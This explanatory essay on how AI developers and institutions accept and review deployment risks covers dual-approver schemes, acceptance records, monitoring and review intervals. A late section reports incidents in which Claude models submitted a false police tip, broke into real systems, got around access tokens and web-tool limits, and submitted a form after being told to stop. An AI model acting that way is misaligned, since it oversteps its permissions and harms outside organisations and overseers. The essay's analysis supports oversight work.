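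The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic notes that Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has long experience with products that need outside approval before they can be sold. The board is less independent in other respects, because Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, chairs it and will sit on the committee that nominates directors.

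At Anthropic, the people who know the most also have the most to gain, and people with less at stake usually hear about a decision after it is made. The company could correct this by requiring the existing safety and risk committee to approve its most dangerous releases in advance.

### The tests applied to OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does best on access to evidence. It receives reports on each model's abilities and safeguards, and can ask for deeper tests or an independent expert's opinion. It also makes the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework, which stops a product team from avoiding review by calling its model a minor update.

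The group is much weaker on appointment and removal. OpenAI's leadership appoints members to one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision for the group. New members may notice things that others have stopped seeing, but a member who opposed a big launch might reasonably wonder whether the leaders they annoyed would reappoint them.

Outsiders cannot judge the members' expertise or pay, because the framework does not name them. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported in April 2025 that an employee named Agarwal had led the group for the previous two months. OpenAI could easily publish the members' names and other jobs, which would show whether any of them were reviewing their own work.

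The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is more independent of the chief executive, Sam Altman, who left the committee in 2024. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Anthropic's committee lacks the advantage of having an outside computer scientist in charge. But OpenAI's committee can apply its knowledge only to the releases it chooses to examine.

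### Joint approval or one advised decision-maker

A serious argument for OpenAI's arrangement is that when one person decides, everybody knows who made the decision, and the company can act quickly. Also, a chief executive who can be vetoed has a strong incentive to give the veto to a friend. An adviser without a veto may speak more freely, since nobody needs to lobby them or choose them for being agreeable.

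A veto can also become a bargaining tool. A head of safety who wants a larger budget could keep finding fault with a release until they get it. And because both approvers must agree, the more cautious one wins every disagreement, even one about how much risk is worth taking.

Most of these problems have remedies. The board can choose the second approver, and the company can require that written reasons for a refusal address only the risk. Accountability can stay clear if the accountable executive answers for the decision and the second approver answers for the quality of the check. An adviser's lack of power is harder to remedy, because a chief executive under commercial pressure is most likely to ignore advice when a launch is worth the most.

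How much is lost depends on how often the chief executive overrules the adviser. Suppose each of them, judging independently, would pass an unsafe release with probability p. The chief executive sticks to any refusal of their own, but overrules the adviser's objections with probability v. The chance that an unsafe release goes ahead is then:

P(release) = p² + v·p(1 − p)

This is the earlier formula for two approvers, with v in place of the correlation r. So an adviser whose objections fail half the time gives the same protection as a second approver who has a veto but whose verdicts correlate at 0.5 with the chief executive's. With p = 0.2, an unsafe release gets through 12% of the time, as before.

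The calculation assumes that the chief executive overrules good and bad objections equally often. Defenders of a single decision-maker would say that a capable one can tell good objections from bad. Suppose the chief executive overrules 10% of objections to unsafe releases and 60% of objections to safe ones. With the same approval rates as before (0.2 for unsafe releases and 0.9 for safe ones), 5.6% of unsafe releases and 86.4% of safe ones would go ahead. If the second approver had a veto, the figures would be 4% and 81%.

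If 10% of releases are unsafe, the advised chief executive approves about 30 extra safe releases for each extra unsafe one. That trade-off is good for an email feature but terrible for a model that might help to kill thousands of people. The case for a veto is therefore strongest in tier 3, and an adviser may well be enough for less dangerous decisions that still deserve a second opinion.

The figures of 10% and 60% are invented, but a company could collect real ones. OpenAI commits to documenting its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, so it could count how often the leadership overruled the group and check later which was right. If the leadership has never overruled the group, giving the group a veto would have changed nothing so far, and OpenAI would lose little by granting one.

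### When the two approvers disagree

Anthropic's policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The most natural reading is that a plan needs both approvals to go ahead. But the chief executive could argue that running the company includes settling disputes between its staff, and the officer could reply that interpreting the policy is part of the officer's job. If a competitor's launch were a week away, they would have to argue about the procedure and the model at the same time.

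A company should decide in advance what happens when the two approvers disagree. The simplest rule is that a refusal stands, but either approver can refer it to a committee of directors who have no large shareholding and no close ties to the executives. The committee could uphold the refusal, order a particular test or suggest a smaller release, such as one to 500 vetted customers. A smaller release would still need both approvals, because an untested compromise could be worse than either original plan.

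It is less clear whether the committee should be able to overrule the second approver. Without that power, one stubborn person could block a safe and valuable model indefinitely. But the executive may treat the second approver as an obstacle to get past before reaching the directors if the committee can overrule a refusal. A reasonable compromise for tier 3 is to let the committee overrule a refusal only if its members are unanimous and sign the acceptance record themselves, with the refusal attached. The release would then still have a second approval from people accountable for it.

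Many disagreements will end before they reach a committee because one person gives way, as the honest official usually did in Schikora's bribery experiment. An approver who changes a recorded verdict should therefore have to explain why, so the company can see whether new evidence persuaded them or they got tired of arguing.

### Absence and emergencies

The second approver needs a deputy who passes the same tests, which rules out anyone who works for the accountable executive. If both the approver and the deputy are unavailable, the company should accept no new tier 3 risks until one of them returns. Anthropic's policy has no provision for an absent officer. OpenAI's lets the chief executive designate someone else to decide, which solves the problem of absence but sets no limits on the choice, so the chief executive could designate the head of product on launch day. A company should bar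 anyone whose bonus depends on the release from being designated.

In an emergency, two people must agree to proceed, but either approver or the on-call safety engineer should be able to order a stop alone. This power should cover training runs as well as released models. Pausing training loses little progress, because engineers can save the model's state and resume from the same point.

"Stop" has to mean moving to a safer state, which does not always mean switching something off. For example, a developer might use one model to monitor another for dangerous requests. Turning off the monitoring model would increase the risk, so doing so should require two approvals, like any other loosening of a safeguard. The developer should list such cases beforehand, since an engineer on call at night may not have time to work them out.

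OpenAI has a fast track for suddenly developing risks of severe harm. The advisory group can review a report urgently, while its chair works with the leadership on an immediate response. This process is better than an emergency rule that bypasses the advisers, although the leadership could still act without them.

Occasionally a company will need to release something quickly to make people safer. For example, attackers might get around a model's filters in a way that only an updated model can block, and the update might also be slightly more capable. The company should still require two approvals, because an executive under pressure could describe almost any launch as urgent. But the approvers could agree by phone within a few hours, on the evidence available, with the approval expiring after three days unless they have completed a full review.

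Restarting a model after a stop should require both approvals, even if the person who ordered the stop has changed their mind. Otherwise the easiest way to restart it would be to pressure that person. The company should also promise not to punish anyone for a false alarm raised in good faith, because an engineer who has seen a colleague lose a promotion over one will wait for more evidence before raising an alarm.

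## Preparing and signing the acceptance record

Two approvers with enough independence and power can still misunderstand the risk they are accepting if their evidence is poor. Both need the same evidence package and time to read it.

The package should begin by specifying the exact model build to be released, the version of each filter, the tools the model can use and who will get access, because test results for one combination may not hold for another. OpenAI recognises that its existing reports on a model may no longer apply if it lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), publishes the weights or adds significant features.

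Each threat scenario should describe who might cause harm, what resources they have and which steps they would have to complete. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from forming an idea to releasing the weapon. Splitting the threat into stages helps approvers, because a model that helps only with the easy stages is less worrying than one that helps where most people fail.

Approvers also need to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. The company's internal report disclosed these gaps, which an approver would have had no reason to suspect from the scores alone. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had badly underestimated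 the model.

OpenAI has a useful method for assessing safeguards, in which staff list the ways the harm could happen, match each to a safeguard, then choose how to measure that safeguard and what result would be good enough. They might measure how long the company takes to fix a newly discovered way around a filter, or how many accounts a tester can create before anyone notices. The company should choose the passing result before it sees the scores, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it gets.

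The package should then estimate the residual risk, the benefits, and the risks and costs of the alternatives. If the approvers can only release the model to everyone or cancel it, they will probably release it. They may choose differently if they can also wait three months or start with a few hundred customers. Staff who disagree should write their own objections, because the product team could soften them in a summary.

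### What developers and governments put in writing

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the threats the company considered, the test results for each model, the safeguards and how well they work, the residual risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. If the company has deployed an important internal model since the last report, it must explain how it decided to do so and whether that decision still looks reasonable. Both approvers also receive the internal criticism, so they can see objections that the drafters did not accept.

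A Risk Report describes many models as they stood on one date, up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Someone approving a particular release would still need a shorter document about it.

OpenAI divides the evidence between two reports. A Capabilities Report contains the results of automated tests, plus any observations that affect how to interpret them. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would indicate a dangerous ability. A Safeguards Report describes how severe harm could occur, which safeguards address each route, how well they work, what risk remains and any notable limitations of the information. The structure is clear, but OpenAI doesn't list benefits or dissent among the contents of either report. The reports also cover only severe harm, which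 OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an attack that killed 200 people would fall below the threshold.

The EU's Model Report has the strictest requirements for explaining why risks are accepted. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires a developer to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The justification must include a safety margin to allow for tests that missed an ability, similar assessments that proved wrong, and attackers who get around the safeguards. The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that it can't choose only flattering ones.

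The Code requires the developer to explain how it decided to proceed, but does not require it to say who signed. The developer must normally get the report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The Office can allow another 15 business days if it considers the developer to be acting in good faith, as long as the developer sends an interim version containing the justification straight away.

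Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's budget office issued in 2025, requires US federal agencies to complete a signed impact assessment before deploying "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The assessment must cover the system's purpose, expected benefits, data, potential harms, costs and schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The reviewer's comments go into the document and to the person accepting the risk, who must sign the assessment.

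This rule works well for showing criticism to the person who decides, but the reviewer can only advise. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements, including the independent review, after explaining in writing why meeting the requirement would increase risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The officer must recertify each waiver every year.

MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security still used the memorandum's definition of high-impact AI in a directive issued in September 2026.

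| Document | Benefits | Criticism | When the case would fail | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Yes | Internal feedback goes to both approvers | Plans for monitoring, but no required list of conditions | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI's two reports | Not listed | An outside expert's opinion, if the advisory group wants one | Limitations of the information | Chief executive or a designate |
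| EU Model Report | Not listed | Outside evaluators' reports, where available | Yes, the foreseeable conditions | An account of how the company decided, with no signature |
| M-25-21 impact assessment | Yes, with costs | Comments from an independent reviewer | A schedule for reassessment | The person accepting the risk, who signs |

A company could combine Anthropic's internal criticism, OpenAI's matching of threats to safeguards, the EU's failure conditions and the US requirement for a signature. It would still have to add the second signature itself, because only Anthropic's process requires two executives to approve.

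### The NHS clinical safety case

England's health service has two standards for the safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the hospitals and surgeries that use their products. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, a manufacturer must produce a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong for patients, and a clinical safety case report, which argues that the product is safe enough to use. A clinical safety officer reviews both documents and, according to the NHS, uses clinical experience to judge whether the measures against each hazard are appropriate and effective.

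The standards also apply to AI. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* covers software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. It tells organisations to assign a clinical safety officer and write their own safety case and hazard log. The hazards include missing or incorrect information and late notes. The guidance also warns that generative AI may acquire new functions unintentionally or through users' instructions, so a safety case could go out of date without anyone installing an update.

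Requiring a safety case from both the manufacturer and the user makes sense because the same product can be riskier in one place than another. An AI scribe that records every word in a quiet surgery might miss a patient's allergy in a noisy emergency department. For the same reason, an AI developer can't use its own acceptance record to accept risks on behalf of a hospital, which knows its own patients and staff.

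NHS England also checks some products itself, and under its *Clinical Safety* requirements it issues a Clinical Authority to Release only after the safety documents have passed review and sign-off. This gives someone outside the manufacturer a veto, which no AI developer's published policy does.

The NHS's *111 Referral Standard* is not an AI system, but its approval page is a simple model for a signature block. It shows that a clinical safety officer approved version 0.3 on 16 May 2022 and a clinical lead approved it four days later. The page also lists a safety group as a required approver but gives no date, so a reader can't tell whether the group approved it.

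Finding enough qualified people is difficult. SSLMCs, which advises local GPs, considers it unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own safety officer and suggests that regional NHS bodies fund a trained GP to do the job for several practices. Small AI developers could share a second approver in the same way, if the contract protected each company's secrets. The standards may soon change, because NHS England consulted on both until 11 September 2026 (*Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*).

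### A published decision under uncertainty

Anthropic's February 2026 decision about Claude Opus 4.6 is a useful test of how much an outsider can learn from a published determination. Anthropic had to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, roughly the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If it had, Anthropic's policy required the company to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

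Anthropic found it hard to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but decided that it had not. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one with this decision. It therefore probably did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

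The announcement does not name the people who made the determination or give any test results. It refers to the documents published with the two models. The sabotage report is an "external-facing version", so staff may have seen evidence that the public did not.

Publishing the doubt was better than announcing a confident pass, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement which evidence decided the outcome or whether anyone at the company disagreed. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its policy. Its current threshold for automated research requires either a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. An acceptance record should therefore state which version of the policy the approvers applied, or a later reader may judge their decision against the wrong test.

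### Two views before one decision

Each approver should read the package and record a view before seeing the other's. Anthropic sends the same papers to both of its approvers but has not published a rule requiring this. Without such a rule, the first approver's view may influence the second, as with the nurses who heard the dose from a colleague before checking it.

Before they discuss the case, each approver should write down an estimate of the residual risk, the weakest piece of evidence and what would change their mind. This is more useful than a bare "approve" or "refuse". Suppose one approver puts the chance of a serious attack at 1 in 5,000 and the other at 1 in 300. If they had talked first, they might have agreed that the risk was "low". With both numbers written down, they have to find out why their estimates differ. Perhaps one assumed that an attacker would get a single account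 and the other assumed dozens. They can then ask the testers to try opening more accounts.

People tend to defend a view they have committed to, so the form should call each approver's initial view provisional. The company should keep both views as originally written, even if the approvers later agree.

The approvers should also check the evidence behind any summary, especially if an AI model wrote it. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that the US government's personnel office generally doesn't treat an AI's assessment of a job applicant as a principal basis for the decision if an official reviews the underlying record before adopting it. If the official simply ratifies the assessment, the office does treat it as a principal basis. By the same reasoning, an executive who reads only an AI-written summary of the tests has let the AI do most of the judging.

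*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) adds that human colleagues often signal when they are unsure, while current AI systems sound about equally fluent whether or not they have good grounds. Approvers can't rely on tone to find the weak parts of an AI-written report, so they should check the raw results behind any claim that could change the decision.

### A worked acceptance record

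Suppose the model in the opening example is called Larkspur 2, and the product team has asked to release it to the public. After reading the package and discussing their provisional views, the two approvers sign this record.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release to at most 500 organisations whose identity the company has checked. This record does not cover public release or publishing the weights. |
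| System | Larkspur 2, build 2.0.7, with filters version 14. No web access or fine-tuning. |
| Tier and policy | Tier 3, under release policy version 5 |
| Threat | Someone with an undergraduate science degree uses the model to make a biological weapon that kills dozens of people or more. |
| Ability without filters | In a written planning exercise, 20 science graduates using the model completed 61% of the steps. Another 20 using only web search completed 38%. |
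| Limits of that test | It lasted two days and involved no laboratory work. It does not rule out serious help. |
| Safeguards | In ten days of testing this build, outsiders got a dangerous answer in 9 of 1,000 attempts, compared with 720 of 1,000 without filters. The company suspends an account after five blocked requests about weapons. |
| Residual risk | About a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an attack over six months. Plausible range: 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500. |
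| Benefits | Trial customers, including 14 hospitals, save about 9,000 staff hours a month. |
| Alternatives | Public release now: about 1 in 1,000. Wait three months for better filters, then release to the same 500 organisations: about 1 in 30,000, but trial customers lose 27,000 staff hours. |
| Dissent | Two of six internal reviewers would wait, because ten days may be too short to find rare ways past the filters. Their memo is attached. |
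| Conditions | The head of security arranges 20 more days of outside testing by 14 March 2027. The head of safeguards finishes the better filters by 14 April. |
| The case fails if | Any method gets past the filters in more than 3 of 100 attempts, one person obtains several accounts, or the system changes. |
| Expires | 14 July 2027 |
| Provisional views on public release, 11 January | Pellow: approve, 1 in 5,000. Dass: refuse, 1 in 300. |
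| Accountable executive | Ruth Pellow, chief executive. Signed 14 January 2027. |
| Second approver | Imran Dass, independent risk approver. Signed 14 January 2027. |

The estimate of residual risk multiplies three numbers. The analysts assume that one person with access will seriously try to make a weapon during the six months, that this person has a 5% chance of getting a dangerous answer, and that the answer has a 1 in 500 chance of turning a failed plan into a successful attack:

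1 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

For public release they assume ten such people, which gives 1 in 1,000.

The 5% comes from the filter tests. If each attempt succeeds 0.9% of the time and the company suspends the account after five failures, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.991⁵, or about 4.4%, which the analysts rounded up. With 100 attempts, the chance would be about 60%. The filters depend heavily on the account limit, so the case fails if one person can obtain several accounts. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but a skilled attacker who learned from each refusal would succeed more often, and one who found a reliable method could share it.

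The 1 in 500 figure has the weakest support, because no one has good data on how often a model's answer would make the difference. The range in the record comes from varying that figure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25. Some people would think that saving staff time doesn't justify even a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing dozens of people, but they can at least dispute a stated number with two named people.

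Dykstra proposes six conditions for acting accountably on a system that nobody fully understands: a defined scope with explicit assumptions, evidence that others can inspect, assigned responsibility, visible unknowns, the ability to act on what people know, and upkeep as things change. The Larkspur record is weakest on evidence, since a single page can't contain the results of 1,000 attempts. Each figure should link to raw data that nobody can alter after the approvers sign. Samwald and colleagues require developers to keep detailed documentation of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, which would be a sensible minimum for these records too.

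### A vague record of the same decision

The company could instead have written this:

> Larkspur 2 has completed extensive safety testing, including testing by external experts. Robust safeguards are in place, and the remaining risk is low and in line with other leading models. The leadership team has approved the launch, subject to ongoing monitoring.
>
> Signed: R. Pellow, for the leadership team

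An acceptance record can be accurate and still omit details an auditor needs. Suppose that in May an outsider publishes a way around the filters, and an auditor asks whether the company should have withdrawn the model. A full record gives the auditor a build number to test and a limit of 3 successes in 100 attempts. The auditor can also ask the head of security for the results of the extra testing due in March.

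The vague record doesn't identify the build, so the auditor can't tell whether the testers examined the version that customers used. "Extensive" could mean ten days or an afternoon. "Low" could mean 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, and the comparison with other leading models doesn't show which.

The auditor also wouldn't learn that two reviewers wanted to wait, that the approvers had originally disagreed, or that they had considered a smaller release. Nobody is assigned to do the "ongoing monitoring", and no result would require the company to stop. The signature has no date and the approval never expires, so the company could still be relying on it in 2030.

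A company's lawyers may prefer the vague version, since a regulator or a victim's family could quote "1 in 10,000" after an attack. That is a drawback of keeping honest records, but vagueness is not a reliable defence, as the fine on TSB's former chief information officer showed.

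## Reviewing accepted risks after deployment

The Larkspur 2 record runs for six months. In that time, customers may ask for web access, an outsider may find a new way past the filters, and two of the conditions will fall due. If nobody looks at the record again until July, it may describe a risk that has since changed, which management review is meant to prevent.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

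ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and records used to manage AI. It does not specify how safe a particular model must be.

Top management must review the system at planned intervals, which the company chooses. Top management means the people who direct the organisation at the highest level, or the heads of a division if the system covers only that division. The company can't hand the review to its compliance team, although that team may prepare the papers.

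The standard lists what the managers must consider. The right-hand column applies each item to Larkspur 2.

| Required input | Example |
|---|---|
| Progress on actions from earlier reviews | Whether the extra outside testing took place |
| Changes inside and outside the organisation | A new law, or cuts to the monitoring team |
| Changes in what interested parties need and expect | Hospitals asking for web access |
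| Performance, including trends in rule breaches and corrections, monitoring results and audit results | How often testers get past the filters |
| Opportunities for improvement | A filter that blocks more attacks |

The managers must then decide what to improve and whether the management system needs to change, and the company must keep evidence of the results. They could do all this without asking whether Larkspur 2 should stay on sale. Other clauses partly address this by requiring the company to repeat its risk assessments at planned intervals and whenever significant changes occur, and to revise safeguards that don't work. It makes sense to put the results of this work on the same agenda.

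Internal auditors check whether the company follows the standard and its own rules. They must be impartial, so they shouldn't audit their own work. An auditor might report that the head of security missed the March deadline for testing, but the managers would have to decide whether to stop sales, pay for more testers or allow more time.

The standard also requires designated management to approve the plan for treating AI risks and to accept the residual risks. This rules out acceptance by silence, but one manager can meet the requirement, and the company chooses that manager. It could choose the head of product to accept the risks of a product they want to launch.

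An outside body can certify that a company meets ISO 42001. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter audit each year. A certificate is decent evidence that the company has the required roles, records and reviews, at least in the areas the auditors sampled. It doesn't show that the residual risk is low, because the company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. It may also cover only some of the company's products. A customer should ask for the certificate's scope and for an example of something the last management review changed. OpenAI names ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach to risk, which is a weaker claim than saying it holds a certificate covering a particular product.

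### How often developers look again

| Review | Interval |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Every three to six months |
| Anthropic's updates to its board on reports of noncompliance | Quarterly |
| Anthropic's outside review of procedure | About once a year |
| OpenAI's assessment of its Frontier Governance Framework | At least every 12 months |
| OpenAI's decision on whether to update a Model Report | Every six months |
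| Updated Model Reports under the EU Code, for a developer's most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |

Anthropic's directors receive quarterly updates on suspected breaches of the policy, whether or not the company substantiated them. These updates might not reveal a risk that had grown while everyone followed the policy.

The yearly outside review assesses whether Anthropic kept its main procedural commitments. The policy excludes substantive outcomes from the review's focus, so a reviewer could discover that the chief executive never approved a Risk Report but would not be asked whether the report had underestimated the danger. The review is still worthwhile because a missing approval is much easier to prove than a bad estimate.

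Anthropic has a separate process for outside reviewers to criticize the reasoning. They receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic commits to this only when the trust requests it, or when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. The board and the trust may finish their review before the outside reviewers do, so the criticism could arrive too late to affect their view. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review completed first, and may later require this.

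OpenAI's yearly assessment covers whether the framework is adequate. If the assessment shows that the company has not followed the EU Code, OpenAI commits to writing and carrying out a plan to fix the problem. The six-monthly decision is about individual models. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

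The first two exceptions are somewhat questionable. A model's abilities can stay the same while attackers get better at defeating its filters. A planned release may be delayed, or the older model may stay on sale after the new one arrives. OpenAI promises an update whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined, so the exceptions matter mainly when nobody has noticed the change.

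Companies can also lengthen the interval between evaluations. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It attributed the delay to improving the tests, and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Better tests justify a three-day delay, but Anthropic could have made time for them by keeping the three-month interval and allowing short, documented extensions.

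### Events that should reopen an acceptance early

If a company reviews a model every six months, and a problem is equally likely to start on any day, the next review will be three months away on average when the problem starts. The company therefore also needs a list of events that trigger an immediate review of an accepted risk.

OpenAI gives three examples of events that could require a new Model Report: further training that materially changes a model's abilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has already analysed in public. A slow assessment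 therefore delays the deadline.

Words like "materially" and "significantly" leave the judgement to people who may be busy with the next launch. A company can avoid some arguments by listing in each acceptance record the specific events that should prompt a review.

| Event | Example for Larkspur 2 |
|---|---|
| New ability | A later test finds that the model can plan a step it previously got wrong |
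| New tool or wider access | A customer connects it to laboratory equipment |
| Incident or near miss | A user gets a dangerous answer, even if nobody acts on it |
| Failed safeguard | A method beats the filters in more than 3 of 100 attempts |
| Missed condition | The extra outside testing does not finish on time |
| Discredited evidence | Staff learn that the model recognised the test and behaved differently |

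Anyone who sees one of these events should be able to reopen the acceptance. The company should not add customers or loosen safeguards until both approvers have reviewed it. The acceptance should lapse if they don't renew it within a fixed time, perhaps five working days for a tier 3 risk.

A numerical limit will cause some false alarms. Suppose staff try 100 attacks on Larkspur's filters every week, and more than three successes trigger an alarm. If the true success rate stays at 0.9%, the chance of an alarm in a given week is about 1.3%, and the chance of at least one over 26 weeks is about 29%. If the true rate rose to 5%, the chance of an alarm in the first week would be about 74%. One false alarm every year or two seems acceptable for that level of detection, provided staff respond first by running several hundred more attempts rather than by cutting off every hospital.

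### How a false police tip led Anthropic to suspend internet access

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a website that collects tips for the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Police later found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

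On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts (records of what its models had done) from cybersecurity tests. It found signs that Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all such tests that day. A week later, it reported three cases in which models had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found these in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

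The false tip came to light on 28 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic ended the automated process that produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests. The company told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

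Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, so detection accounts for almost 90% of the delay. The 481 million transcripts may not have included the tip. Even if they did, a search for break-ins could reasonably have ranked a false form submission as less severe. To find unexpected behaviour, a company also needs people to read some transcripts at random, but a random sample can miss rare problems. If they read 3,000 of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found nothing wrong, the true rate of problems could still be about 0.1%, or 9,200 transcripts.

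Nine days is also too long to wait before telling the people affected. The delay did no harm here because the tip was in a spam folder, but detectives could otherwise have spent those days following a false lead. A company should notify the affected organisation within a day or two, even if the company is still investigating.

On 9 October, two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report describes four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld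 the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal but restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company also took some public evaluations offline or discontinued them, and began removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for working around restrictions.

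The suspension has a drawback, because customers use Claude on the live web and tests on an imitation of it may miss problems that appear only on real sites. But Anthropic's tolerance for live testing depended on noticing mistakes quickly, and the company took ten weeks to notice this one. Suspending access was therefore reasonable even though the known harm was small.

New tools for detecting and blocking such actions stopped all the reported cases when Anthropic tested them. This check is necessary, but it is weak evidence about future cases because the developers presumably knew what the tools had to catch. The model's instructions may need as much work as the tools. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the instructions had not prohibited submitting forms. A clearer instruction might have prevented that case, but in a separate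 one the same model submitted a form after being told to stop before doing so.

Restoring internet access will loosen a safeguard, so it should require two approvals and a clear standard for reliable monitoring. For example, staff could plant 100 forbidden actions in test runs and require the monitors to catch at least 99 within an hour. Anthropic had already set similar conditions for its own teams. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that teams reassigned during an earlier pause had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work.

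The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, stopped making internet access standard in its cyber tests after a similar incident. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access while asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

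The institute had chosen to allow internet access, so it could revisit that decision. In Anthropic's four break-ins, an outside partner had connected the tests to the internet by mistake, and Claude had been told it had no access. Nobody had accepted that risk because nobody knew about it. Reviewers should therefore check that a system's actual settings match its acceptance record. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that when staff looked, they found various faulty settings that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

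The next Risk Report, due by about February 2027, will presumably have to cover the suspension. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning behaviour a model's developers did not intend, was low. The October cases may not overturn that conclusion, but they are evidence about how quickly the company would notice if it were wrong. Anthropic says in its share-sale filing that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

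### What organisations that buy AI do

Most organisations that use AI buy it from someone else, so they have to review risks without seeing most of the developer's evidence. Research on these organisations mainly covers whether they test their systems and who is accountable, with little on how often senior managers reconsider a risk.

The best figures for hospitals come from *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025), which uses a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. Of these, 65% used predictive models, mostly supplied by the company that provided their electronic records. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias. Richer hospitals were more likely to have run these checks. A hospital that had tested a model only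 once, years earlier, could still answer yes, so the share that keeps checking is probably lower.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of 118 banks and other financial firms, found that 84% had someone accountable for their approach to AI. But most named three or more accountable people or bodies, which may recreate the problem of making a leadership team accountable. Nearly half said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had built it. A manager who only partly understands a system can still review complaints, error rates and changes by the supplier, but can't say much about why the system fails.

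There is less evidence on government. In 2025 New York State's comptroller audited four state agencies' use of AI and concluded that the state had given agencies too little guidance to ensure they used it accurately and fairly. Four agencies can't represent a whole government, but an agency without clear rules for using AI is unlikely to have good rules for reopening decisions about it.

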